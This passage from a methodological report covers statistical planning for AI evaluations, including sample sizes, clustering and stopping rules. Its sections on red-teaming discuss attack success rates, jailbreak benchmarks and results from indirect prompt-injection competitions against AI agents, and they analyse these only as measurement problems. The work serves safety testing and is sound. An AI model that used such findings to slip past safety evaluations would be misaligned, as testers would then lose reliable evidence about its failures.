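4. Draw the hidden scores and mark each attempt as right or wrong.
5. Average the attempts at each item, subtract B's average from A's, and average these differences within each cluster.
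6. Run the planned test, for example a t-test on the cluster averages. Record a success if the result is significant and favours A.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 at least 10,000 times. The share of successes is the assurance.
8. Repeat the whole simulation with A's accuracy equal to B's. If the test finds a significant difference in either direction more than about 5% of the time, choose another test and start again.
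9. Change the number of clusters until the assurance reaches the target.

Without step 8, a faulty test can look powerful, as the normal version of McNemar's test did with 100 questions.

The program also needs a rule for data sets on which the test fails. When both models get nearly everything right, every cluster average may be the same, giving the t-test a standard error of zero. The evaluator should decide in advance to count such a result as not significant. Regressions with random effects can fail less visibly. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated right-or-wrong scores with weak clustering, it sometimes estimated all the variances between clusters and questions as zero and so ignored the clustering.

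The variances in step 3 are variances of the hidden scores, not the ω² and ICC of the earlier formulas. The evaluator can simulate one very large benchmark for each of several draws, calculate ω² and the ICC of the differences from the simulated success rates, and compare these with the intended prior. The simulation should use the accuracies expected of the new models, because the same split of hidden variance produces a much smaller ω² at 97% accuracy than at 60%.

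## What does assurance offer red-team evaluations?

A red-team evaluation usually tests one model to find out how often it fails under attack, or whether it fails at all. A failure is an attempt in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and most papers call the failure rate the "attack success rate". Because there is no second model whose results can be subtracted, differences between scenarios and between attackers remain in the result.

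### The average rate and the chance of any failure

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers use "attack success rate" for different quantities. It can be the share of single attempts that produce a failure, or the share of harmful requests that produce at least one failure in a fixed number of attempts. The second quantity rises with the number of attempts even if the model stays the same. In one published comparison, a method with a reported rate of 89% had 392 attempts at each request, while the other method, with a reported rate of 31%, had one. A request that produces a failure in 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts.

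The share of requests that fail at least once is also a poor guide to the average failure rate. Suppose half of the requests fail at least once in 100 attempts. Every request might have a failure rate of about 0.7%, or half might fail every time and the rest never, for an average of 50%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a result of this kind in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* when they sent 50 harmful requests to an older open model 100 times each, without changing the wording. One automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder method, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, found at least one for all 50.

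Red-teaming that aims only to find examples of a problem so that developers can fix it needs neither assurance nor power, because one example is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism. Sample size matters when someone wants to draw a conclusion from the failure rate or from the absence of failures.

### A failure rate for each scenario

The beta-binomial model gives each scenario its own failure rate, θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. The rates vary across scenarios according to a Beta(α, β) distribution, and given θ, the attempts are independent. Then

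average failure rate = α / (α + β)

ICC = 1 / (α + β + 1)

At an ICC near 1, each scenario fails almost always or almost never. The usual design effect applies to the average failure rate, so 1,000 attempts (50 scenarios with 20 attempts each) are equivalent to about 345 independent attempts at an ICC of 0.1 and about 116 at 0.4.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits this model to 159 harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts at each. The tests covered all 12 combinations of three automated attack tools, two language models and two judges. The fitted values of α and β imply ICCs from 0.06 to 0.63, with a median of about 0.23. The table shows the six combinations that used one of the judges. The average rates and ICCs were calculated for this report from the fitted values.

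| Attack tool and model | Average failure rate | ICC | Requests that failed within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.63 | 75% |
| Tool 1, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 0.32 | 100% |
| Tool 2, GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 0.28 | 93% |
| Tool 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.06 | 98% |
| Tool 3, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Tool 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.14 | 99% |

The first and fourth rows show why the spread matters. The average rate is five times as high in the first row, but all 1,000 attempts failed for a quarter of the requests there, compared with 2% in the fourth.

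The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. In the other three, too many requests had rates close to 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues could still use the model to predict, from 100 attempts per request, the share of requests that would fail within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed rate instead gave an average error of 12 points, because a request with no failures in the first 100 attempts then counts as one that can never fail.

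### Repeating the same prompt

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, which refuses most harmful requests, on 100 harmful prompts and estimated a separate refusal probability for each. The prior for every prompt was Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours probabilities near 0 or 1. After r refusals in n attempts at a prompt, the posterior for that prompt is Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r).

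With the randomness switched off, the model refused 98 of the 100 prompts. With ordinary sampling and 50 attempts per prompt, the most likely number of prompts with a refusal probability above 95% was 94, and at least one prompt had a very low refusal probability. A single run with the randomness off could not have distinguished prompts the model always refuses from those it usually refuses.

The number of repeats limits how much the evaluator can conclude about one prompt. Under this prior, ten refusals in ten attempts give a 69% probability that the refusal rate is above 95%, and fifty in fifty raise that probability to 98%. Longjohn and colleagues also tried choosing the next prompt based on what was still uncertain after the earlier answers. This saved attempts when they compared two models' answers, but gave no significant advantage for refusals, because most prompts produced similar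 results.

They treat the prompts as a fixed list of unrelated items. A planner who wants to generalise to other harmful prompts needs to assume a common distribution across prompts, as in Feng's model or the hierarchical models of Luettgau and colleagues.

The two studies suggest different priors for the ICC of a model that rarely fails. In Feng's data, the three combinations with average rates below 7% had ICCs of only 0.06 to 0.11. In Longjohn's, a few prompts seem to have produced most of the failures, which points to a much higher ICC. One likely reason is that Feng's attack tools changed the wording between attempts, whereas Longjohn's team repeated the same wording. Changing the wording adds variance within a scenario, which lowers the ICC because differences between scenarios then make up a smaller share of the total variance. The ICC therefore depends on how the attempts differ as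 well as on the scenarios and the model.

### Sizing a test against a threshold

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's failure rate is below 10%, and the true rate is 5%. For 80% power, a one-sided 5% test needs about

[(1.645 × √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.05]² = 183

independent attempts. With 20 attempts per scenario and Feng's median ICC of 0.23, the design effect raises this to about 980 attempts, or 50 scenarios after rounding up.

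With 50 scenarios, power ranges from 40% at the highest of the twelve ICCs from Feng's data to over 99% at the lowest. If we treat the twelve ICCs as equally likely, the assurance is 77%. About 55 scenarios would raise it to 80%. Spreading the original 1,000 attempts over 200 scenarios, with five attempts each, would raise it to 99%.

The twelve ICCs are a convenient prior but not a strong one, since they come from two models and one set of requests. The normal approximation is also rough at the highest ICCs, so simulating from the beta-binomial model would be safer there.

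With a fixed number of attempts, an evaluator who makes only one per scenario gets the most precise average but learns nothing about the ICC. Feng and colleagues simulated different ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among requests. Their estimate of α, which governs how quickly the share of broken requests grows with more attempts, was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. It is therefore reasonable to repeat each scenario a few times, accepting a less precise average in exchange for a better prior for the next evaluation.

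### Detecting a rare failure

One failure is enough to reject the null hypothesis that a model never fails. The power of that test is the probability of seeing at least one failure, and averaging this probability over a prior on the ICC gives the assurance of detection.

For a single scenario, the chance of no failure in m attempts is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)

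Take an average failure rate of 1% and an ICC of 0.5, so that α is 0.01 and β is 0.99. This is an original example with invented inputs. The formula becomes

(1 − 0.01/1) × (1 − 0.01/2) × … × (1 − 0.01/m)

The first attempt at a scenario has a 1% chance of revealing a failure. If 19 attempts have revealed none, the scenario is probably safe, and the twentieth has only a 0.05% chance. An attempt at a new scenario is then 20 times as likely to reveal a failure.

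With 20 attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in one scenario is 96.5%. Across 50 scenarios it is 0.965 to the power of 50, or about 16%, so the evaluation has an 84% chance of detecting the problem. With 200 scenarios and five attempts each, the chance of detection is 99%. If all 1,000 attempts were independent, it would be over 99.99%.

The next table shows the same calculation for ICCs of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, along with the average of the results, weighted by prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The prior is wide because the two studies disagree. Every design uses 1,000 attempts.

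| Design | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.9 | Assurance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 20 attempts each | over 99% | 84% | 50% | 79% |
| 100 scenarios, 10 attempts each | over 99% | 95% | 73% | 91% |
| 200 scenarios, 5 attempts each | over 99% | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| 1,000 scenarios, 1 attempt each | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

At an ICC of 0.5, making 1,000 attempts at each of 50 scenarios (50,000 in all) gives a 98% chance of detection. Using 200 scenarios gives a slightly higher chance with only 1,000 attempts in total.

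Even that assumes that every scenario can eventually fail. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of the model in which some scenarios never fail, for instance because a filter always blocks the request. If 98% of scenarios never fail, a sample of 50 has at most a 64% chance of including one that can, however many attempts the evaluator makes. With 200 scenarios, that maximum rises to 98%.

The judge can also produce a false detection. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of at least one apparent failure in 1,000 attempts. A person should therefore check each flagged answer before the evaluator counts it. For the average rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

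measured rate = true positive rate × true failure rate + false positive rate × (1 − true failure rate)

If the true failure rate is 1%, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would flag about 2.9% of all answers. More attempts would make this estimate more precise but would not correct its bias.

### What a clean result rules out

If n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 attempts with no failures, the bound is 0.3%.

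The rule raises the chance of a clean attempt to the power n, which is valid only if the attempts are independent. When attempts share scenarios, a clean result is more likely at any given average rate, so it is weaker evidence that the rate is low. The table gives the beta-binomial bound on the average rate over a wider pool of similar scenarios.

| ICC | No failures in 50 scenarios × 20 attempts | No failures in 200 scenarios × 5 attempts |
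|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 0.55% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.65% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 1.5% |

In the last row, repeats add nothing, and the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios. An evaluator who doesn't know the ICC can report this figure as a cautious bound. Dividing n by the design effect is a poor shortcut. At an ICC of 0.5 with 50 scenarios, it gives a bound of over 3%, nearly twice the correct figure, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures.

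The evaluator cannot estimate the ICC from a clean result either, because there are no failures whose clustering could be measured. The evidence has to come from other models or from attacks that succeed. If the model does sometimes fail, a clean result should make a high ICC more plausible. Under the prior in the detection example and an average failure rate of 1%, no failures in 50 scenarios with 20 attempts each would raise the probability that the ICC is 0.9 from 25% to 60%.

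### How evenly do human attackers succeed?

Two public competitions show how failure rates vary when people do the attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Average rates ranged from 4.2% to 36.8%, depending on the kind of rule the attacker tried to make the model break and the attack's route.

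*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios counted, but against Opus in only 13.

Attackers made about 12,000 attempts against Opus, an average of 324 per scenario. If its failure rate had been 0.5% in every scenario, with attempts spread evenly, about seven scenarios would have had no failures, but 24 had none. An original calculation with the beta-binomial model gives an ICC of about 0.03, or less if attackers made fewer attempts on the scenarios without failures. With 324 attempts per scenario, even an ICC of 0.03 gives a design effect of about nine.

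Attacks also cluster by attacker. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Even if those 50 had contributed equally, the effective number of attackers would have been at most about 64, not 464. Activity doesn't measure skill, so a planner would also need to know how much success rates vary between people who attack the same scenario.

Some attacks worked in more than one scenario. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Failures in different scenarios can therefore share a cause, and an analysis that clusters only by scenario will still overstate how much information the data contain.

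The competition's published intervals are narrow. For agents that use tools, Dziemian and colleagues report a failure rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. About 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval of this width, but the competition's attempts covered at most 18 scenarios. For a prediction about new scenarios, an ICC of only 0.01 would widen the interval to about one percentage point either side of the estimate.

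### Attackers who learn

Attackers learn from earlier attempts, whereas one patient's outcome does not normally affect how the next patient responds to treatment. The beta-binomial model assumes that a scenario's failure rate stays fixed, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula for repeated independent attempts may not describe an attack that adapts.

The size of the effect varies. In Dziemian's competition, successes against most models grew roughly in proportion to attempts, but for several models they rose more steeply at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and reused it. In initial tests for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker that saw the results of its earlier attempts did no better over ten turns than ten independent first attempts.

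If attackers do learn, the detection table is probably too pessimistic about long campaigns, because later attempts are more likely to succeed than the model assumes. The zero-failure bound describes attackers with the skill and time of those in the test, so it provides little information about someone who continues for another month.

One solution is to treat a whole campaign by one team as the unit. Learning within a campaign then doesn't invalidate the calculation, provided that teams don't share what they find. If each team has a 20% chance of breaking the model, ten teams have an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, and the planner can average this probability over a prior on each team's chance of success. But if all ten teams failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would still be 26%, which is weak evidence that the model is safe.

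### Scenarios chosen for their severity

The larger of the two competitions used 44 scenarios that its organisers wrote by hand. Designers of most safety tests choose scenarios in a similar way, because the harm would be serious or because experts suspect a weakness. The average failure rate across such scenarios therefore does not estimate how often a deployed model will fail. At most, the ICC can describe variation across other scenarios that the same people might have written for the same purpose.

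The average failure rate may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model that fails in one scenario out of 50 has a low average, but if that scenario involves helping someone build a weapon, the developer will care about it far more than about the other 49. Longjohn and colleagues therefore report the lowest refusal probability among their prompts and the number of prompts above a limit.

The advice to spread attempts thinly across many scenarios no longer holds when the worst scenario on a fixed list matters most. Suppose one scenario has a failure rate of 10%. Five attempts at it have a 41% chance of producing at least one failure, and 20 attempts have an 88% chance. Adding 150 milder scenarios does not raise either chance.

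Assurance still applies, but the prior goes on the failure rate of the bad scenario instead of the ICC. If that rate is 5%, 10% or 30%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, the assurance of detecting a failure is 47% with five attempts and 85% with 20. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which scenario is the bad one, so every scenario severe enough to matter needs 20 attempts.

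## When do other ways of handling an unknown variance do better?

Assurance is a study's power averaged over the prior, so power at the true variance can be lower. In the three-value example, 1,060 units give 80% assurance, but power is only about 55% if the variance is the largest of the three values. A planner who can't accept that risk can plan a larger sample from the start or use early data to set the final size.

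### Planning for a high variance

The simplest protection is to calculate power at a high but plausible variance. In the three-value example this takes 1,938 units, and power is then at least 80% at every variance in the prior. The drawback is that the true variance is lower three times out of four, and the study is then larger than necessary, with 98% power or more.

If there is a pilot, planners can use the upper confidence limit on its standard deviation as the bad case. Simulations in Browne's *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (1995) suggest that a one-sided 80% limit gives the planned power in at least 80% of trials. Whitehead, Julious and colleagues calculated how much larger this makes the main trial in *Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (2015). They compared it with a method by Julious and Owen that adds only enough patients to restore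 the average power to its target. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies the ordinary sample size.

| Patients in the pilot | Julious and Owen, 80% power | 80% upper limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.29 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.19 |

The Julious and Owen method is equivalent to assurance, because averaging power over the variances that the pilot makes plausible, with no other information in the prior, gives the same formula. Using the 80% limit after a 20-patient pilot gives an average power of about 87% by this formula.

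A more cautious rule also makes a larger pilot worthwhile, because the upper limit falls as the pilot grows. For a target difference of a fifth of a standard deviation and 80% power, Whitehead and colleagues found the pilot size that minimises the total number of patients. It is 20 per arm with the Julious and Owen method (432 per arm including the main trial), 39 with the 80% limit (496 in total) and 61 with the 95% limit (554 in total).

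These factors apply to the variance between independent patients. For the variance between clusters, a pilot with eight clusters would give an 80% limit of 1.8 times the estimate and a 95% limit of 3.2 times, even if the pilot measured each cluster's level exactly.

### Choosing how often a study may fall short

Kunzmann and colleagues describe a "quantile approach", in which the planner chooses both a target power and the probability of reaching it. In their survival trial, where the uncertain quantity was the treatment effect, 2,588 patients gave an average power of 80%. They needed 9,806 patients for a 90% chance of having at least 80% power.

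The calculation is easy when the prior is on the variance. Power falls as the variance rises, so a sample size that reaches the target power at the prior's 90th percentile has a 90% chance of reaching it at the true variance. Browne's upper limit uses the same reasoning but relies only on the pilot.

A three-value prior is too coarse for this approach, because the required size stays at 969 for any probability up to 75% and then jumps to 1,938. The next table, calculated for this report, uses a log-normal prior with the same median and the same spread on the log scale.

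| Rule | Units | Chance that power is at least 80% | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at the median variance | 969 | 50% | 77% |
| 80% assurance | about 1,060 | 57% | 80% |
| Power at the mean variance | 1,093 | 60% | 81% |
| 80% chance of 80% power | 1,464 | 80% | 89% |
| 90% chance of 80% power | 1,816 | 90% | 93% |

When sized for 80% assurance, the study has a 43% chance of having less than 80% power, though the shortfall is usually small. The chance that power is below 50% is about 5%. Raising the chance of at least 80% power from 57% to 90% requires 71% more units.

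The quantile approach doesn't depend on how large the variance could be beyond the chosen percentile. If the largest 5% of variances in the prior doubled, a 90% chance of 80% power would still require 1,816 units. That helps a planner who can't justify the far tail of a prior, but the planner could also miss a small chance that the study will be nearly useless.

### Averaging sample sizes instead of power

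Lewis and Julious start from a pilot's confidence interval for the ICC, calculate the required sample size at each value and average the sizes. Their main trial needs 50 clusters for 90% power if the ICC is exactly 0.05. Averaging gives 54 to 100 clusters, depending on the pilot and on how they calculate the interval, while planning at the upper 95% limit gives 116 to 400.

The required size is linear in the ICC, so the average required size is the size required at the average ICC. The published results imply average ICCs of roughly 0.055 to 0.125. These exceed the pilot's estimate of 0.05 because the ICC can't be negative, so most of the uncertainty is above that estimate.

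Williamson and colleagues mistakenly object that the method treats every ICC in the interval as equally likely. The integral in the paper does look that way, but the calculation moves through the interval by percentiles, which gives likelier values more weight. With equal weights, the pilot that led to 100 clusters would have led to more than 200. They also object, correctly, that the method ignores uncertainty about everything except the ICC, as Lewis and Julious acknowledge.

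A more basic problem is that an average sample size does not guarantee any particular average power. In the three-value example with a 90% target, the average size is about 1,460 units, which gives an assurance of only 88%. Lewis and Julious also calculated that if the true ICC were at the 95th percentile of its interval, their trials would have 46% to 75% power, depending on the pilot and the type of interval.

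The method's advantage is that it needs only a pilot and a standard formula. Lewis and Julious suggest using it alongside other evidence about the ICC, including a Bayesian calculation of average power.

### Measuring the variance partway through

A planner can also postpone part of the decision. In an internal pilot, the first part of the main study doubles as the pilot. *Sample size recalculation based on the prevalence in a randomized test-treatment study* credits the approach to Wittes and Brittain. It has four steps:

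1. Plan the study with the best available guess of the variance, and start collecting data.
2. Partway through, estimate the variance from the data so far.
3. Recalculate the sample size with the new variance and the original target difference.
4. Continue to the new size, and include all the data in the final analysis.

The blood-pressure trial needed 63 patients per arm for a variance of 100. If the variance among the first 32 patients per arm turns out to be 200, the trial needs 126 per arm, so the researchers recruit 94 more for each arm.

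The researchers can do this without learning which treatment is ahead. *Estimation after blinded sample size reassessment* (Posch, Klinglmueller and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual method, which is to calculate one variance for all the patients together, ignoring which arm each patient is in. The result is slightly too high because the difference between the arms adds about a quarter of its square to the variance. A true difference of 5 points adds about 6 to a variance of 100.

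Adjusting the sample size after a first stage hardly changes the false-positive rate. In the simulations by Posch and colleagues, the rate rose by at most about half a percentage point, and only when the first stage had fewer than ten patients per arm. For a different kind of trial, *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* found a worst-case rate of 5.64% instead of 5% in small samples, and corrected it by testing at the 4.38% level.

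However, the estimated effect can be a little too small. If the early difference between the arms is large by chance, it raises the pooled variance and lengthens the trial, and the later patients dilute the overestimate. If the early difference is small by chance, the trial stays shorter and the underestimate remains.

Checking the effect itself is much riskier. If an evaluator tests for significance at the 5% level halfway through, stops if the result is significant, and otherwise tests again at the end, the false-positive rate is about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14%. According to RAPS's *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist sponsors*, the international guideline on adaptive trials requires stricter safeguards when the people adjusting the sample size can see the results by arm.

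A benchmark comparison has a simple equivalent of blinding. If each answer is right or wrong and both models attempt each item once, a script can report only how often exactly one model is right. The evaluator can estimate the variance from this discordance rate without learning which model is ahead. If the items are independent and the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, however many items the evaluator decides to add. The exact version of McNemar's test therefore keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5%.

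The variance estimate is still imprecise, but it is much better than most planners' guesses. After 300 items, a discordance rate of 11% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, or 16% of its value.

Re-estimating the variance partway through is clearly better if the evaluator can change the size freely. In the three-value example, an evaluator who could measure the variance perfectly at that point would finish with 485, 969 or 1,938 units and have 80% power in every case. The average size would be 1,090 units, only 3% more than the fixed 1,060 needed for 80% assurance. The fixed size also averages about 80% power, but its power ranges from 99% when the variance is smallest to 55% when it is largest.

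Checking the variance partway through works less well for the variance between clusters. *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials* notes that many cluster trials begin with little knowledge of how strongly outcomes cluster, so there is a strong case for estimating this during the trial. But a trial with 12 hospitals has too few clusters to give a useful estimate at the halfway point. A benchmark with 278 short passages would supply 139 clusters by then, which is plenty, but one with 14 subjects would never supply enough.

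### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An automated evaluation can update its estimate after every batch of attempts instead of only once. Pilditch built a tool for this, optstop, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The tool stops the evaluation when the 97% credible interval for a score, which contains the score with 97% posterior probability, is narrower than a chosen width. It also stops the evaluation if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

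Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. The settings combined three kinds of score (right or wrong, a mark from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with low, medium and high performance. Each evaluation ran in full while the tool recorded where it would have stopped.

Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. The average reduction was 95% for continuous scores, 75% for marks and 73% for right-or-wrong answers, which carry the least information per attempt. The scores at the stopping point differed from the scores from all the planned attempts by at most 2.2 percentage points.

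The tool can stop repeating one item while continuing with others, or end a model's whole evaluation on a task even if the model has not tried every item. In five of the nine settings, the shortened run still covered every item, so it saved only repeats. In the other four, it stopped after 54 to 152 items.

The savings also depend on how wasteful the original plan was. With 100 items and five attempts each, stopping at the same five-point width saved 46% and 52% on two right-or-wrong tests. If the plan has only one attempt per item, the only way to save is to skip items. Pilditch also found that fixed runs of the same reduced length, in random order, would have given almost the same scores. The benefit comes mainly from finding the right length during the run, and a planner with a good estimate of the variance could have chosen that length in advance.

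Estimating each model's score to within a narrow interval can still leave a comparison between models underpowered. A 97% interval five points wide corresponds to a standard error of about 1.15 points for one model. An unpaired comparison of two models measured with that precision has 80% power only for differences of about 4.6 points or more. The tool also stops each model separately, so the two may finish with different sets of items, and only the shared items are useful for a paired test. To detect a three-point difference with 80% power, an evaluator could instead apply the stopping rule to the paired differences and continue until their 97% interval is about 4.65 points wide.

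The interval also needs to include the right sources of variation. When Pilditch simulated items drawn from a wider pool, nominal 94% intervals contained the pool's true average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and the model's indirect estimate of the average. A more specific explanation is that the tool averages the success rates of the items it has seen, which leaves out the variation from the choice of items. In the simulation, that variation equaled the variation from testing each item ten times. Leaving it out would reduce the coverage of a 94% interval to about 82%, close to what Pilditch found.

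The tool is therefore better suited to measuring benchmark accuracy than generalised accuracy. When Pilditch replayed the right-or-wrong and continuous evaluations in 15 different orders, the interval contained the full benchmark score all 90 times. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new items would need to add the variation between items to the stopping rule, or the evaluation would end too soon.

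When successes are rare, a run of failures can make the success rate look precisely known. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool by default multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.65%, a run without this safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. The safeguard applies only to average scores near zero, so an evaluator looking for rare harmful answers should score a harmful answer as 1 and a refusal as 0. With the opposite scoring, a model that refuses 99.5% of requests would get no extra attempts.

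### Why use a prior if more data are cheap?

A strong objection to assurance is that elaborate beliefs about the variance seem pointless when these methods let the evaluator measure it quickly. A drug trial takes years, but an evaluator can often run a pilot in an hour and extend the evaluation the same afternoon.

When an automated benchmark has unused items and a flexible budget, re-estimating the sample size partway through does better than fixing it in advance from a prior. It costs about the same on average, and power varies less with the true variance. The prior is then useful mainly for choosing the size of the first batch.

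Other evaluations are harder to extend:

- **Items written by experts.** The evaluator has to hire the writers before knowing how the models' results vary. A second batch written months later may also differ in difficulty or style.
- **Human red-teamers.** They usually work for an agreed number of days, and by the second round they have learned from the first, so the new attempts are not more of the same.
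- **Human participants.** A study of people using AI needs a recruitment budget and often ethical approval for a stated number of people.
- **Outside tests.** An independent tester may have access to a model for only a week or two before its release. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, can include a rule for extending the test, but only if the tester will have the time and money to follow it.

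Even automated evaluations can require a lot of compute. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. If an evaluation has too few clusters and can't add more, as with a finished benchmark, extra attempts can raise power only up to a ceiling.

A prior also helps when an evaluation can be enlarged only up to a fixed limit. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns that re-estimation can greatly increase the sample size if the original assumptions were wrong. In the three-value example, the evaluator has a one-in-four chance of needing 1,938 units. If the budget covers only 1,500, power in that case is 69%, and assurance for the whole plan is 77%. The evaluator can calculate these figures before starting and decide whether to ask for a larger reserve.

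The best method therefore depends on what the evaluator can still change after the first results.

| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can add independent items or many small clusters | Re-estimate the variance partway through |
| The aim is one model's score on a fixed list, with many attempts per item | Stop at a chosen precision |
| The size is fixed in advance, and the organisation runs many similar evaluations | Assurance |
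| The size is fixed in advance, and one missed difference would be very costly | Bad-case or quantile sizing |
| The size can grow up to a limit | Re-estimation, with assurance to choose the limit |

The third and fourth rows differ in who bears the risk. An organisation that runs fifty comparisons a year can accept low power in some of them if the average is good. A tester with one chance to detect a dangerous change in a model gets no benefit from high power in other studies.

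### What a larger study is worth

All these rules start from a target such as 80%, which is a convention. Kunzmann and colleagues also consider choosing the size that maximises the expected benefit minus the cost:

expected value = value of a correct detection × probability of success − cost of the sample

In their survival trial, an average power of 80% is the best choice if a correct positive result is worth about 20,500 times the cost of one patient, or roughly $615 million at $30,000 per patient. If the result were worth only $300 million, the best trial would have 1,590 patients instead of 2,588, and its average power would be 71%.

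The same reasoning works with a prior on the variance. In the three-value example, raising assurance from 80% to 90% takes about 500 more units. If a real three-point difference certainly exists, the increase is worthwhile only if the value of detecting it exceeds about 5,000 times the cost of a unit. If there is only an even chance that the difference exists, the required value doubles. An evaluator paying a fraction of a cent per item might easily justify the larger study, but one paying an expert $500 per item would need the detection to be worth at least $2.5 million.

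*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* applies this idea during an evaluation that aims to choose the best of several model configurations. Before each query, the method compares how much the answer could improve the choice with the money, time or human grading it would require, and it signals when to stop. On results from three benchmarks, it usually came closer to the best configuration than a standard alternative did, with less money or fewer queries. The approach suits a developer choosing which configuration to use, who can fairly easily estimate the value of a better choice. It is harder to apply to a safety test, where the evaluator would have to assign a numerical loss to failing to notice a dangerous model.
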